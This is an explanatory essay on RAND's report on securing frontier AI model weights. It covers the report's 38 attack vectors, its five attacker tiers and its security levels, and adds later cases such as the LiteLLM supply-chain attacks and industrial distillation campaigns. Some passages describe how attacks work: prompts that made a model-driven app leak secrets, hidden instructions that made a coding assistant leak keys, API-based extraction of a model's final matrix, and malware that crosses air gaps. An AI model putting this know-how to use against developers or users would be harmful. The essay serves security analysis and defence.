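# Attack Vectors and Attacker Tiers in RAND's Report on Securing AI Model Weights

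## What does the report want to protect, and which attackers does it consider?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They encode its capabilities, and anyone with a copy can run the model. In May 2024 RAND, a policy research organisation in California, published *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study of how somebody might steal the weights from the company that trained them. The report lists 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to reaching, accessing or copying the weights. It sorts attacking operations into five tiers, estimates how likely each tier is to succeed with each method, and describes the protection needed against each tier. It focuses on frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time, and mainly on large language models, the kind behind chatbots.

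### Why a stolen copy is so useful

Training a frontier model takes data, skilled researchers and a great deal of computing power. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids all of this, and needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the developers fixed before training. They put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. They convert this to $0.0065 per word, which must be a slip for per thousand words. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them.

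The thief's copy also runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can take it back. Nevo and colleagues count at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. They cite press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

RAND's July 2026 follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the value of a weight file with that of stolen know-how. It points out that anyone who holds a weight file can run the model, or train it further for new purposes, without doing any research of their own. A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone who also has the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. But a recipe can improve every later model that its new owner builds, so some know-how may be worth more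 to a rival state than any single set of weights.

The 2024 study concentrates on weights partly because they are easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many employees need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had sole control of it. Weights fill terabytes of storage, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, so a company can put an interface in front of it that answers queries and makes the weights hard to copy. However, paying customers expect to reach the model over the internet at any hour, which limits how far a company can isolate the machines that hold the weights.

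Nevo and colleagues leave much of AI security out of the study. They exclude data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to corrupt the model, and hostile instructions hidden in a model's input, unless those instructions cause code to run. They also exclude theft of architecture, training data or source code, and misuse of a model through its ordinary customer interface. Models whose weights have been released to the public are excluded too, because there is no point in guarding any particular copy. The catalogue of attacks does include model distillation, which is training a new model on another model's outputs, even though it doesn't involve taking the original weights file.

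In a follow-up study that fills part of the gap, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same method to algorithmic know-how and identify 44 attack vectors, six of them new. Several of the new vectors are nontechnical, involving only a former employee or a careless conversation.

### How the authors built the catalogue

Five of the six authors worked at RAND, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the study. The study lists the sixth, Dan Lahav, under the firm Pattern Labs. He is chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's own page about the study.

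The study relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. (Its concluding chapter gives the total as 31, but the breakdown by profession adds up to 32.) Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight in information security, and four had previously worked at such companies. Six came from government national security work, six from the wider security industry, and two specialised in insider threats, meaning people with legitimate access who misuse it. More than half of the panel had therefore worked for the kind of company the study is meant to protect, which should make them good judges of how these companies store and use weights. The six government specialists probably knew the most about what a foreign intelligence service can do, but they were a small group.

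The authors also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage. From this reading and the experts' suggestions they drew up candidate methods, then looked for evidence that somebody had carried out each one. A method entered the list on any of three grounds:

- The authors found a documented case of its successful use in the real world.
- A majority of the experts who commented on it judged it nascent but likely.
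- Several experts testified that real cases existed but that the evidence was not public.

*Securing AI Model Weights* states that attackers have used "the vast majority" of the methods it lists in real environments. A case counts if the method worked against any digital system, even if the target was not an AI company or its model weights. The evidence therefore shows that attackers can use these methods, but not how well they would work against a particular AI laboratory.

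The report includes several AI-specific attacks based on expert opinion, since such attacks had little history in 2024. A majority of the experts who commented may be only a handful of people. Testimony about secret cases supports a small number of advanced techniques that some states use, and outside readers cannot check it. Leaving these techniques out would have been worse, though, because a catalogue built only from published incidents would omit whatever the most capable attackers have managed to hide. In the few cases where the report has no direct evidence to show, it offers analogous examples.

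RAND's researchers also considered organising the list of attack vectors around MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. They decided against it because they wanted policymakers with no security background to understand the list.

### The five tiers

RAND calls its tiers operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each definition sets a rough upper limit on the people, time and money behind one operation.

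| Tier and title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Access and infrastructure at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
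| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less expertise | Several months for the professionals | Up to $1 million for the professionals, far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure but no access to the target; for an insider, significant legitimate access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
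| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, plus the same state resources |

The titles are only examples, and the definition governs when the two disagree. The definitions describe operations, not actors. An experienced hacker who launches an untargeted attack on the whole internet is running an OC1 operation. A capable hacking group that attacks a low-priority target is running an OC2 operation, and the same group might reach OC3 against a target it badly wanted.

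A single state's operations can also fall into different tiers. According to Nevo and colleagues, the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. So neither China nor the United States corresponds to a single tier, and the tier a company faces depends on how much a given state wants its model.

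Each tier is defined to include the capacities of all the tiers below it. RAND treats the five tiers as thresholds on a continuum rather than separate groups of attackers. The steps between tiers are uneven. OC1 and OC2 both involve a single person and differ mainly in that person's skill, patience and equipment, while OC5 has ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of OC4.

The OC4 budget of $10 million for 100 people over a year comes to $100,000 each, which would barely cover salaries. The figure makes sense only as the extra cost of one operation to an agency that has already paid for its tools and networks. Nevo and colleagues similarly warn against judging security by the price of an attack. A way of breaking into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already owns one can use it again for much less.

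*Securing AI Model Weights* mostly assumes that a state attacker is a foreign government trying to take the weights in secret. It adds that a company whose own government is willing to use state power against firms on its soil would find the weights significantly harder to protect than the discussion implies.

### How large are state operations?

To give a sense of what well-resourced states can do, Nevo and colleagues offer several figures, which vary a good deal in quality.

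The best-documented figure is that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. It comes from a classified intelligence budget that Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked to the Washington Post. According to the newspaper's account, which also ran as the Daily Herald's *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, nearly three-quarters of the operations were against top-priority targets.

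However, if the 2011 count used the same definition as a presidential directive of October 2012, it leaves out the kind of operation that would steal model weights. The directive defined offensive operations as ones that "manipulate, disrupt, deny, degrade, or destroy" information or computers. Breaking in quietly to gain access and copy data was called exploitation.

The leaked documents give a more relevant measure in their figures for GENIE, a $652 million project in which US specialists placed hidden software, or implants, in foreign computers, routers and firewalls to control them remotely. Active implants were on 68,975 machines in 2011, but a staff of 1,870 could make full use of only 8,448 of them. The agencies expected to control at least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013, up from 21,252 in 2008, and had brought in an automated system to manage potentially millions. This is direct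 evidence of large-scale intrusion, though it is now old.

The same documents allow a rough check on the tiers. A hundred OC4 operations at the $10 million ceiling would cost $1 billion. The leaked budget puts total spending on cyber operations in fiscal 2013 at $1.02 billion, about a third of it for defence. Other agencies may have had money not included in this total, and most operations presumably cost less than the ceiling, so RAND's rate of more than 100 a year is believable for the United States. But the ceiling for a single OC5 operation, spread over years, is larger than the entire GENIE project's budget for one year.

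Nevo and colleagues report that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, with a further $2.6 billion for training. Their source is a March 2019 article about a budget request, so these are probably the amounts the department requested rather than received, but they are good enough as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The Chinese figure is less reliable. Nevo and colleagues write that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, "implied" in April 2023 that China has more than 175,000 hackers. An implied number is weak evidence, and Wray was speaking to the congressional subcommittee that handles the FBI's funding.

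The estimate that North Korea spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on cyber operations is the weakest. It comes from one man, Kim Heung-Kwang, a former computer science teacher who left the country in 2004. The BBC's 2015 article *North Korean hackers 'could kill', warns key defector* reports that Kim stayed in touch with well-placed people there, but it gives neither a second source for the share nor a sum of money. RAND's range of $400 million to $800 million implies a military budget of about $4 billion, which is not in the article.

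Documents therefore support the OC4 tier, at least for the United States. None of these figures shows an operation of OC5's size, and that tier rests on expert judgement. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. That would explain why the figures show no operation of that size, but it also makes the top tier very hard for outsiders to test.

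### One scale for every attacker

A single scale for ranking attackers works best when their money, time, skill and headcount rise together, but they may not. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) rates an attacker separately on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Infrastructure has four levels and the others have five, which allows 12,500 profiles, compared with RAND's five tiers. The paper is a master's project from Tsinghua University that appeared online in August 2026, and it draws partly on RAND's tiers.

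Two of Zhang's worked examples show how a single scale can hide a mismatch between an attacker's budget and time. One is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone with a university laboratory and less than $1,000, but spends between one and six months on the attack. On RAND's scale, the budget fits OC1 and the time fits OC3. The other is a criminal gang of five with between $50,000 and $1 million and at most a week, which gives it an OC3 budget but a time frame close to OC1. For such cases, RAND advises picking the tier that fits best and adjusting the defences where the real threat differs.

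However, Zhang designed the taxonomy for a different problem, the misuse of models whose weights anyone can download. Technical sophistication therefore means skill in handling AI models rather than in breaking into networks. The scale is also coarse at the top, where the highest levels begin at $10 million, six months and 100 members. An OC4 and an OC5 operation would get almost the same ratings except on funding. RAND's five tiers separate the two more clearly, which matters for weight theft because much of the worry concerns states.

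The single scale fits worst at OC3, which groups insiders with crime syndicates. A senior researcher with a grievance may have no hacking skills or money but can already reach sensitive systems, while a syndicate has tools and expertise but starts outside. Nevo and colleagues group them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures overlap only partly. The tier therefore reflects the investment a defender needs more than the attacker's abilities. Zhang's attributes would separate the two, because Zhang counts an insider position as a form of privileged access and rates money and organisation independently.

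RAND's feasibility scores rate the chance that an operation succeeds with a given method, based on whichever member of a tier is best at that method. Because OC3 groups hackers with employees, its scores describe a combination of the two that may not match any real attacker. Each tier also includes the capacities of the tiers below it, so RAND credits any OC4 operation with whatever a well-placed insider could do. A state agency with a year and trained intelligence officers might well recruit such an insider, but RAND assumes it will succeed.

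Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that the scale simplifies. They chose it because AI companies and policymakers want to match more capable models with stricter security requirements, which requires ranking attackers. Six separate ratings don't provide a ranking, because comparing the patient researcher with the hurried gang, for example, requires first deciding how to weigh patience against money.

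A short scale also gives people a convenient shared vocabulary. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025, which Zhang quotes, refers to "RAND OC3 groups", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the five definitions unchanged. Ranking attackers on one scale loses detail, but that seems worthwhile for setting a security target. A security team worried about a particular adversary would do better to start from that adversary's mix of money, skill and access.

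RAND sets five security levels as targets, SL1 to SL5, each defined as the protection a system needs to withstand operations of the attacker tier with the same number (OC1 to OC5). Systems at the first four levels can "likely thwart" such operations, or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. Since insiders belong to OC3, the SL2 threat model does not cover a company's own staff, whom Nevo and colleagues count among the biggest risks to an SL2 system.

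## How could weights be stolen through software, passwords and the AI system itself?

RAND (2024) divides its 38 attack vectors into nine categories. The first five contain 20 vectors, most of which an attacker can use remotely and without recruiting an employee.

| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaws that the victim has not patched; known flaws with no complete patch; individual zero-days; direct access to zero-days at scale |
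| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering (tricking people); guessing or cracking passwords; exposed credentials; turning a first foothold into wider access |
| Undermining the access control system | Weaknesses in encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; flaws in the access control code; secret keys on which a whole protocol depends |
| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong settings or unenforced policies; extra, less secure copies; alternative, less secure ways to log in |
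| AI-specific attacks | Existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware; deliberately compromised machine-learning components; prompts that trigger code execution; model extraction; model distillation |

Few of these attacks deliver the weights on their own, and real attackers combine them. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had issued a fix more than two years earlier. The attackers used the flaw to install a program that recorded the employee's keystrokes, including a password, which they then used to reach sensitive company material.

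### Flaws in software

An attacker who can run code on a machine can read what it stores and use whatever access it has. The easiest way in is to exploit a flaw that already has a fix, because many people are slow to install fixes. When RAND was writing, automated scans found known security problems on about 40 per cent of websites. Vendors can be slow too, as when Microsoft took months to properly fix a flaw called ProxyNotShell while attackers exploited it on a large scale.

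A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, so updating promptly does not protect against it. A single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Zero-days can also stay secret for years. RAND cites its own 2017 finding that a median of five years passed between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding it. For example, according to reports that RAND cites, the US National Security Agency (NSA) discovered the flaw behind EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a file-sharing protocol, years before the public knew of it and a patch existed.

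RAND treats access to zero-days at scale as a separate vector because defending against someone with 50 zero-days is a different problem from defending against someone with two. Suppose the weights sit behind five layers of defence, each running different software: an employee's laptop, a login system, an internal network, a monitoring tool and a storage server. An attacker with two zero-days can break two layers, but must get through the other three in ways that an alert security team may notice. An attacker with 50, spread over common products, may have one for every layer, including the monitoring tool meant to raise the alarm. Adding a sixth layer of ordinary software would then provide little extra protection. This attacker could also lose a few zero-days to discovery and still have enough to continue, unlike someone with only two.

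A state could get 50 zero-days by passing a law that requires people to disclose them. According to RAND, Chinese law requires people who find a zero-day to disclose it to the state before they tell the company responsible for the product. RAND concludes that the Chinese government probably sees most zero-days reported from China before a patch exists, and cites reports that the government uses them in attacks. Each flaw acquired this way is useful only for a limited time because a fix is already on the way, but new ones keep arriving.

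The best public evidence of an exploit stockpile concerns the United States. The Vault 7 leak, which the Washington Post reported in 2017, showed that the CIA held exploits for the main phone and computer operating systems, several browsers and several makes of router. Stockpiled exploits can also leak to other attackers. RAND reports that Chinese hacking groups acquired one NSA exploit, EpMe, at least four years before its public discovery. Even so, the experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about this vector.

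### Passwords and other credentials

Credentials, such as passwords, encryption keys and browser cookies, prove a user's identity to a system. An attacker with an employee's credentials looks like that employee, so security systems may not detect the intrusion.

Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, gained access to sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung. It relied largely on deceiving people, using messages tailored to particular targets and SIM swapping, or taking over a victim's phone number. It also got past some forms of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. RAND found a criminal service that could bypass them for a subscription of $400 a month. The Lapsus$ cases are good evidence that attackers with little money can breach companies with large security teams, though none of the cases involved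 model weights.

Attackers can also gain access without deceiving anyone. About 6 per cent of all passwords are among the 1,000 most common. Programmers also leave keys in the code they publish. RAND cites a figure of 5.5 in every 1,000 code updates on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

An AI company's most worrying credentials may belong to people outside the research team. RAND's experts said that even well-defended systems often give a few people emergency access to everything, including all the encryption keys. Some of these people work in legal or compliance departments and have little technical training.

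### Defeating access control, or going around it

An access control system controls who can read which files. An attacker who undermines it can forge a login or decrypt a file without stealing anyone's password. RAND expects only a few states to be able to break the underlying encryption by analysis, but a state can also arrange for the encryption to be weak. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption machines, and weakened the devices it sold. The equivalent for weight theft would be a state secretly controlling the supplier of the product that encrypts an AI company's weights.

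Such weaknesses can stay hidden for a long time. The export version of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use, had a backdoor from 1995 that cut its encryption keys to 32 bits, and the public learned of it only in 2023. A 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. Attackers can also use secrets stolen from someone other than the victim. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity, and produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users.

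Attackers can often bypass access controls because somebody has left another way in. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public through a cloud access token that gave access to more data than intended. The data included more than 30,000 internal messages and backups of employees' workstations, which contained passwords and keys. The incident also weakens the argument that weight files of several terabytes are hard to copy unnoticed, because their size helps only if somebody is monitoring the route by which the data leaves.

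Training runs at AI companies save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, and researchers make temporary copies that they forget to delete. The security team may not know these files exist. Attackers stole Uber's user data from backups in a less secure part of its systems, and a forgotten checkpoint would be a similar target.

### Machine-learning software and its components

RAND said in 2024 that there were still few real cases of AI-specific attacks, but warned against being reassured by this. RAND expects machine-learning systems to be more vulnerable than ordinary software because their developers work quickly and build on large amounts of unaudited outside code.

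The first AI-specific vector exploits existing flaws. LeftoverLocals, which became public in January 2024, let a malicious program read data that other programs had left in the memory of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. That data might include weights. The weakness was demonstrated, but no theft through it is known. Attackers did exploit flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, to compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power. RAND lists Ray under deliberately compromised components, but RAND's description of the case fits existing flaws better.

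PyTorch-nightly is a clearer example of deliberate compromise. PyTorch is standard software for building neural networks, and the nightly version gives developers early access to changes. Someone replaced one of its components, torchtriton, with a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Developers who installed the nightly version on Linux then received code that extracted sensitive data from their machines. The attack was aimed at people who build AI, although RAND reports no stolen weights.

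Two attacks in 2026 followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Both involved LiteLLM, a tool that lets programs use more than 100 AI models through a single format. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, explains that thieves want LiteLLM because companies store their access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in its database, so breaking into one server exposes all the keys.

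In March a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build process installed. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only 40 minutes. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) takes its figure from the security firm CloudSEK, which reconstructed who might have been exposed. The figure is therefore better read as a count of possible victims, and CloudSEK says it needs independent verification.

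LiteLLM then reorganised its release process, but attackers succeeded again in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the second attack to a master key that the company accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file containing it but never cancelled the key. An attacker used the key to gain control of the project's code and release a version that stole credentials. The cloud security company Wiz put downloads at about 49,000. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon logins could reach. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, report that the credential-stealing code ran when Python started. LiteLLM's official release system had signed the package, so checking the signature would not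 have exposed it.

Neither attack is known to have reached any model's weights. The thieves wanted keys, and a key to an AI service only lets its holder query the model. But the same malicious package, if installed on an AI laboratory engineer's computer, could collect the credentials for the laboratory's weight storage. In the 2026 follow-up study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts rated software supply chain attacks as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. The experts were judging the theft of know-how rather than weights, but the LiteLLM cases make the rating plausible for both.

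### Prompts that run code

Some applications run code written by a language model. An attacker can word a request so that the model writes code the application's operator never intended to run. RAND's example is MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn mathematical questions into Python programs. An attacker got the model to write code that revealed the application's environment variables, the settings where developers often keep secret keys. MathGPT was a live but small service, and the attack reached the application's settings, not GPT-3's weights.

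The risk depends on what the model is allowed to access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a related 2025 demonstration in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's coding assistant leak source code and Amazon access keys from private projects. An assistant inside an AI laboratory may have access to far more.

### Working out weights from answers

Model extraction means inferring weights from a model's answers to queries. RAND's experts considered it anything from very easy to obviously infeasible. The strongest evidence is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which recovered a small part of several OpenAI models through the interface that ordinary customers use.

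The method relies on the last step of a language model's calculation. By then the model has reduced the text to a list of *h* numbers, which it multiplies by a matrix *W*, the embedding projection matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. Meta's LLaMA 65B model, for example, has 32,000 tokens and an *h* of 8,192, so its 32,000 scores can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. If *H* holds the internal lists for many different queries and *Q* holds the resulting scores, then *Q* = *WH*. With more than *h* queries, an attacker can find *h* by counting the independent directions in *Q*, and a standard factorisation of *Q* gives *W* multiplied by an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix.

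Carlini and colleagues spent under $20 to recover the whole final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from that unknown factor. They also confirmed the models' widths (the value of *h*) as 1,024 and 2,048. They recovered only the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

They did not recover any of the earlier layers, which do most of the model's computation. In LLaMA 65B, the final matrix would contain about 262 million numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the model, and nobody could run the model with that matrix alone. Older methods that reconstruct whole networks do not scale to commercial language models, which are far larger and contain components those methods cannot handle.

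This was a research demonstration on live commercial systems. OpenAI approved it in advance and helped confirm the results, and the researchers then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. RAND also compares the attack to one on early mobile phones, in which an attacker could extract a phone's secret key through repeated queries even though the designers had tried to prevent it. However, a phone key is far smaller than a model with billions of weights.

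### Copying a model by distillation

Distillation copies a model's behavior using only its answers, without recovering its weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) demonstrated this in the laboratory on commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. The researchers used the models' outputs to train their own models, which mimicked the originals accurately and cheaply.

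By 2026 there was also evidence from outside the laboratory. In September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers known as transfer stations, and bought subscriptions in bulk for teams to share.

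According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, distillation is the core of these companies' AI development and makes it much faster and cheaper. The agencies infer that it is the core from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weaker evidence than measuring how much the copied data contributed. The advisory also seems to get at least one detail wrong, since it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The main accusation doesn't depend on this detail, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own accounts of such campaigns.

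*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a better sense of the scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and three of the companies, which one researcher converts to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of these tokens would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model. A third is actually about 8 to 21 times as many, which is still a lot of training data. CNAS admits that outsiders can't measure how much the copying helped. That would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

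RAND's 2024 estimates for distillation now look too low, if success means obtaining enough good answers to improve a rival model. RAND gave a single OC3 or OC4 operation a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success and an OC5 operation 40 to 60 per cent, and marked the vector as one that could change very quickly. Six companies appear to have succeeded without anything like OC5's budget of up to $1 billion for one operation. The advisory doesn't count failed attempts, so we can't use it to calculate a new percentage.

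The advisory doesn't show whether distillation succeeds if success means obtaining the equivalent of the weights. RAND describes distillation as replicating a model's functionality, and none of the three agencies claims that any of the six companies has produced a full equivalent of Claude or GPT. A distiller needs its own base model, computing power and engineers, and gets an imitation that is strongest in the skills it chose to copy. A thief with the weights has the original immediately, including abilities that the developer prevents customers from using. RAND gives both outcomes a single score, but separate ratings would be more useful.

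Distillation and weight theft also call for different defences. Securing the weights doesn't stop distillation, because the copier never touches them. The agencies instead advise AI companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share what they find. Sharing may be the hardest of these, because a developer may see little of what happens on another company's cloud. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to show the customer's questions or the answers to the model's developer. Anthropic may therefore see little of a copying campaign that runs through Amazon.

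## How could weights be stolen through isolated networks, buildings, suppliers and people?

The other four categories in RAND's catalogue contain 18 attack vectors. These matter most to a company that has already dealt with software flaws and weak passwords, because they can work against machines with no internet connection and staff who don't fall for fake login pages. The experts disagreed more about these vectors than about ordinary hacking, and the public evidence is less complete.

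The table gives one of RAND's cases for each vector. "Real operation" means someone used the method against a live target, and "demonstration" means researchers showed it could work. An "allegation" lacks public proof. An "analogy" is a real event that differs from the vector in an important way.

| Category | Attack vector | Case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data or networks | Digital access to air-gapped networks | 17 malware frameworks that spread by USB device | Real operations |
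| | Side-channel attacks | CIA microphones below an Egyptian embassy picked up a cipher machine | Real operation |
| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Soviet agents listened to conversations from up to 1,600 feet away with a beam of light | Real operation |
| Physical access | Direct access to sensitive systems | Fake cleaners put keyloggers on a London bank's computers | Real operation |
| | Planted portable devices | A USB device from a car park infected the US Defense Department in 2008 | Real operation |
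| | Devices in other locations | Chinese officials copied a US commerce secretary's laptop during a visit | Allegation |
| | Evading physical access controls | Activists broke into Verkada's security cameras | Analogy: nobody used this to enter a building |
| | Penetrating hardware security | Researchers froze memory chips to recover encryption keys | Demonstration |
| | Armed break-in | Robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre | Real operation |
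| | Military takeover | Soldiers entered data centres across Myanmar in 2021 | Real operation |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment | SolarWinds | Real operation |
| | Code built into the company's own | A popular JavaScript package stole Bitcoin keys in 2018 | Real operation |
| | Vendors with access | Intruders used a subcontractor's login to reach US government personnel files | Real operation |
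| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence | Real operation |
| | Extortion | Russia threatened the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers | Allegation |
| | Candidate placement | Kim Philby joined British intelligence as a Soviet agent | Real operation |
| | Organisational leverage | Huawei used ordinary business deals to steal trade secrets | Allegation |
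| | Organisationally approved access | The FBI's Carnivore system monitored internet traffic | Analogy: courts authorised it |

None of these cases involved model weights. The Soviet listening device of 1947, which RAND calls a laser microphone, must have used another kind of beam, because nobody built a laser until 1960.

### Why an air gap is not a complete barrier

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or other outside networks. Its operators still have to bring in software updates and, at an AI company, training data, and they have to take finished models out. They usually do this with USB sticks.

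Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, described how attackers exploit this in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Malware first infects an ordinary online computer, perhaps an engineer's, and copies itself onto a USB stick. When somebody plugs the stick into the isolated network, the malware installs itself there, collects files and copies them onto the next stick that someone carries out.

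RAND's main evidence is a 2021 study by the security company ESET, which identified 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years. Almost half exploited a software flaw to run as soon as somebody inserted the device, and almost half let attackers send commands and receive responses. Many ran for years before anyone noticed, so 17 is a minimum. ESET suspects that states were behind all of them, which fits Nevo's view that an air gap makes an attack much harder but not impossible.

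The size of a frontier model gives some extra protection, because its weights are too big for most USB sticks and malware might have to carry them out in pieces over many trips. However, a company that trains models behind an air gap needs a way to bring the finished weights out, and that route must be able to carry the whole file. An attacker who compromised the export drives would not need to split the file.

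Air gaps also fail by accident. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run automated tests to check whether they can communicate with the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on such networks, though RAND doesn't make clear whether this figure applies to each network or to all of them together. An attacker can steal weights through an accidental connection only if they are in a position to use it. But attackers might also provoke a connection by disrupting a critical service, so that staff hurrying to fix it attach debugging equipment to a system that should stay isolated.

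Malware on an isolated computer may not need a USB stick to send data out. Researchers have transmitted data as ultrasound from a computer's internal speaker, and as radio signals from its disk cables and memory. RAND also lists badBIOS, malware that supposedly communicated across air gaps, as if it were an established case, but the claim came from one security consultant, Dragos Ruiu, in 2013. Other specialists found no sign of the malware in files that Ruiu released, and nobody has published a confirmed sample.

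### Why a side channel is more likely to leak a key

A side channel leaks information through a device's physical behaviour, such as its power use, radio emissions or timing. Nevo's example is RSA, a common form of encryption that raises a number to the power of a secret number. A simple program does this by working through the secret number's binary digits. For each digit after the first, it squares the running result, and if the digit is 1, it also multiplies by the original number.

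Suppose the secret number is 13, or 1101 in binary. After the first digit, the program squares and multiplies for each 1 but only squares for each 0. Squaring and multiplying use different amounts of electricity, so somebody who records the power use can read off the digits. Real keys are much longer, and modern software is designed to hide the pattern.

An attacker can steal an encryption key through a side channel because the key is small. If the channel leaked 1,000 bits per second, a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second to leak, while one terabyte of weights would take about 250 years. Real measurements are noisy and may need many repetitions, which makes the weights even harder to get. According to RAND, many people therefore consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way. A stolen key is useful only if the thief can also get the encrypted file, so a side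 channel is normally one step in a longer attack.

Intelligence agencies knew about these leaks long before outside researchers did. The US has known about them since the Second World War, but the first unclassified paper appeared in 1985. The equipment has since become cheap. Researchers have used $3,000 of it to extract decryption keys from outside a room, and have used a phone's microphone to identify passwords from the sound of typing. They have also shown that information can leak between graphics processors in the same system. For AI systems, RAND's report cites demonstrations of these attacks but no known thefts.

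Wiretaps don't have the same size limit. An attacker who taps a cable while a company moves unencrypted weights between machines could capture the whole file.

### Getting into buildings

An intruder who reaches a computer once can often keep access to it. A keylogger records what the user types, including passwords, and other hidden software can copy data whenever the user logs in. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because a legitimate user will eventually unlock the disk.

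The tools can be cheap. RAND found an $80 USB stick that types an attacker's commands and a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that people who would never plug in a stray USB stick might still use a stray cable, but had seen no reports of anyone using the cable in a real attack.

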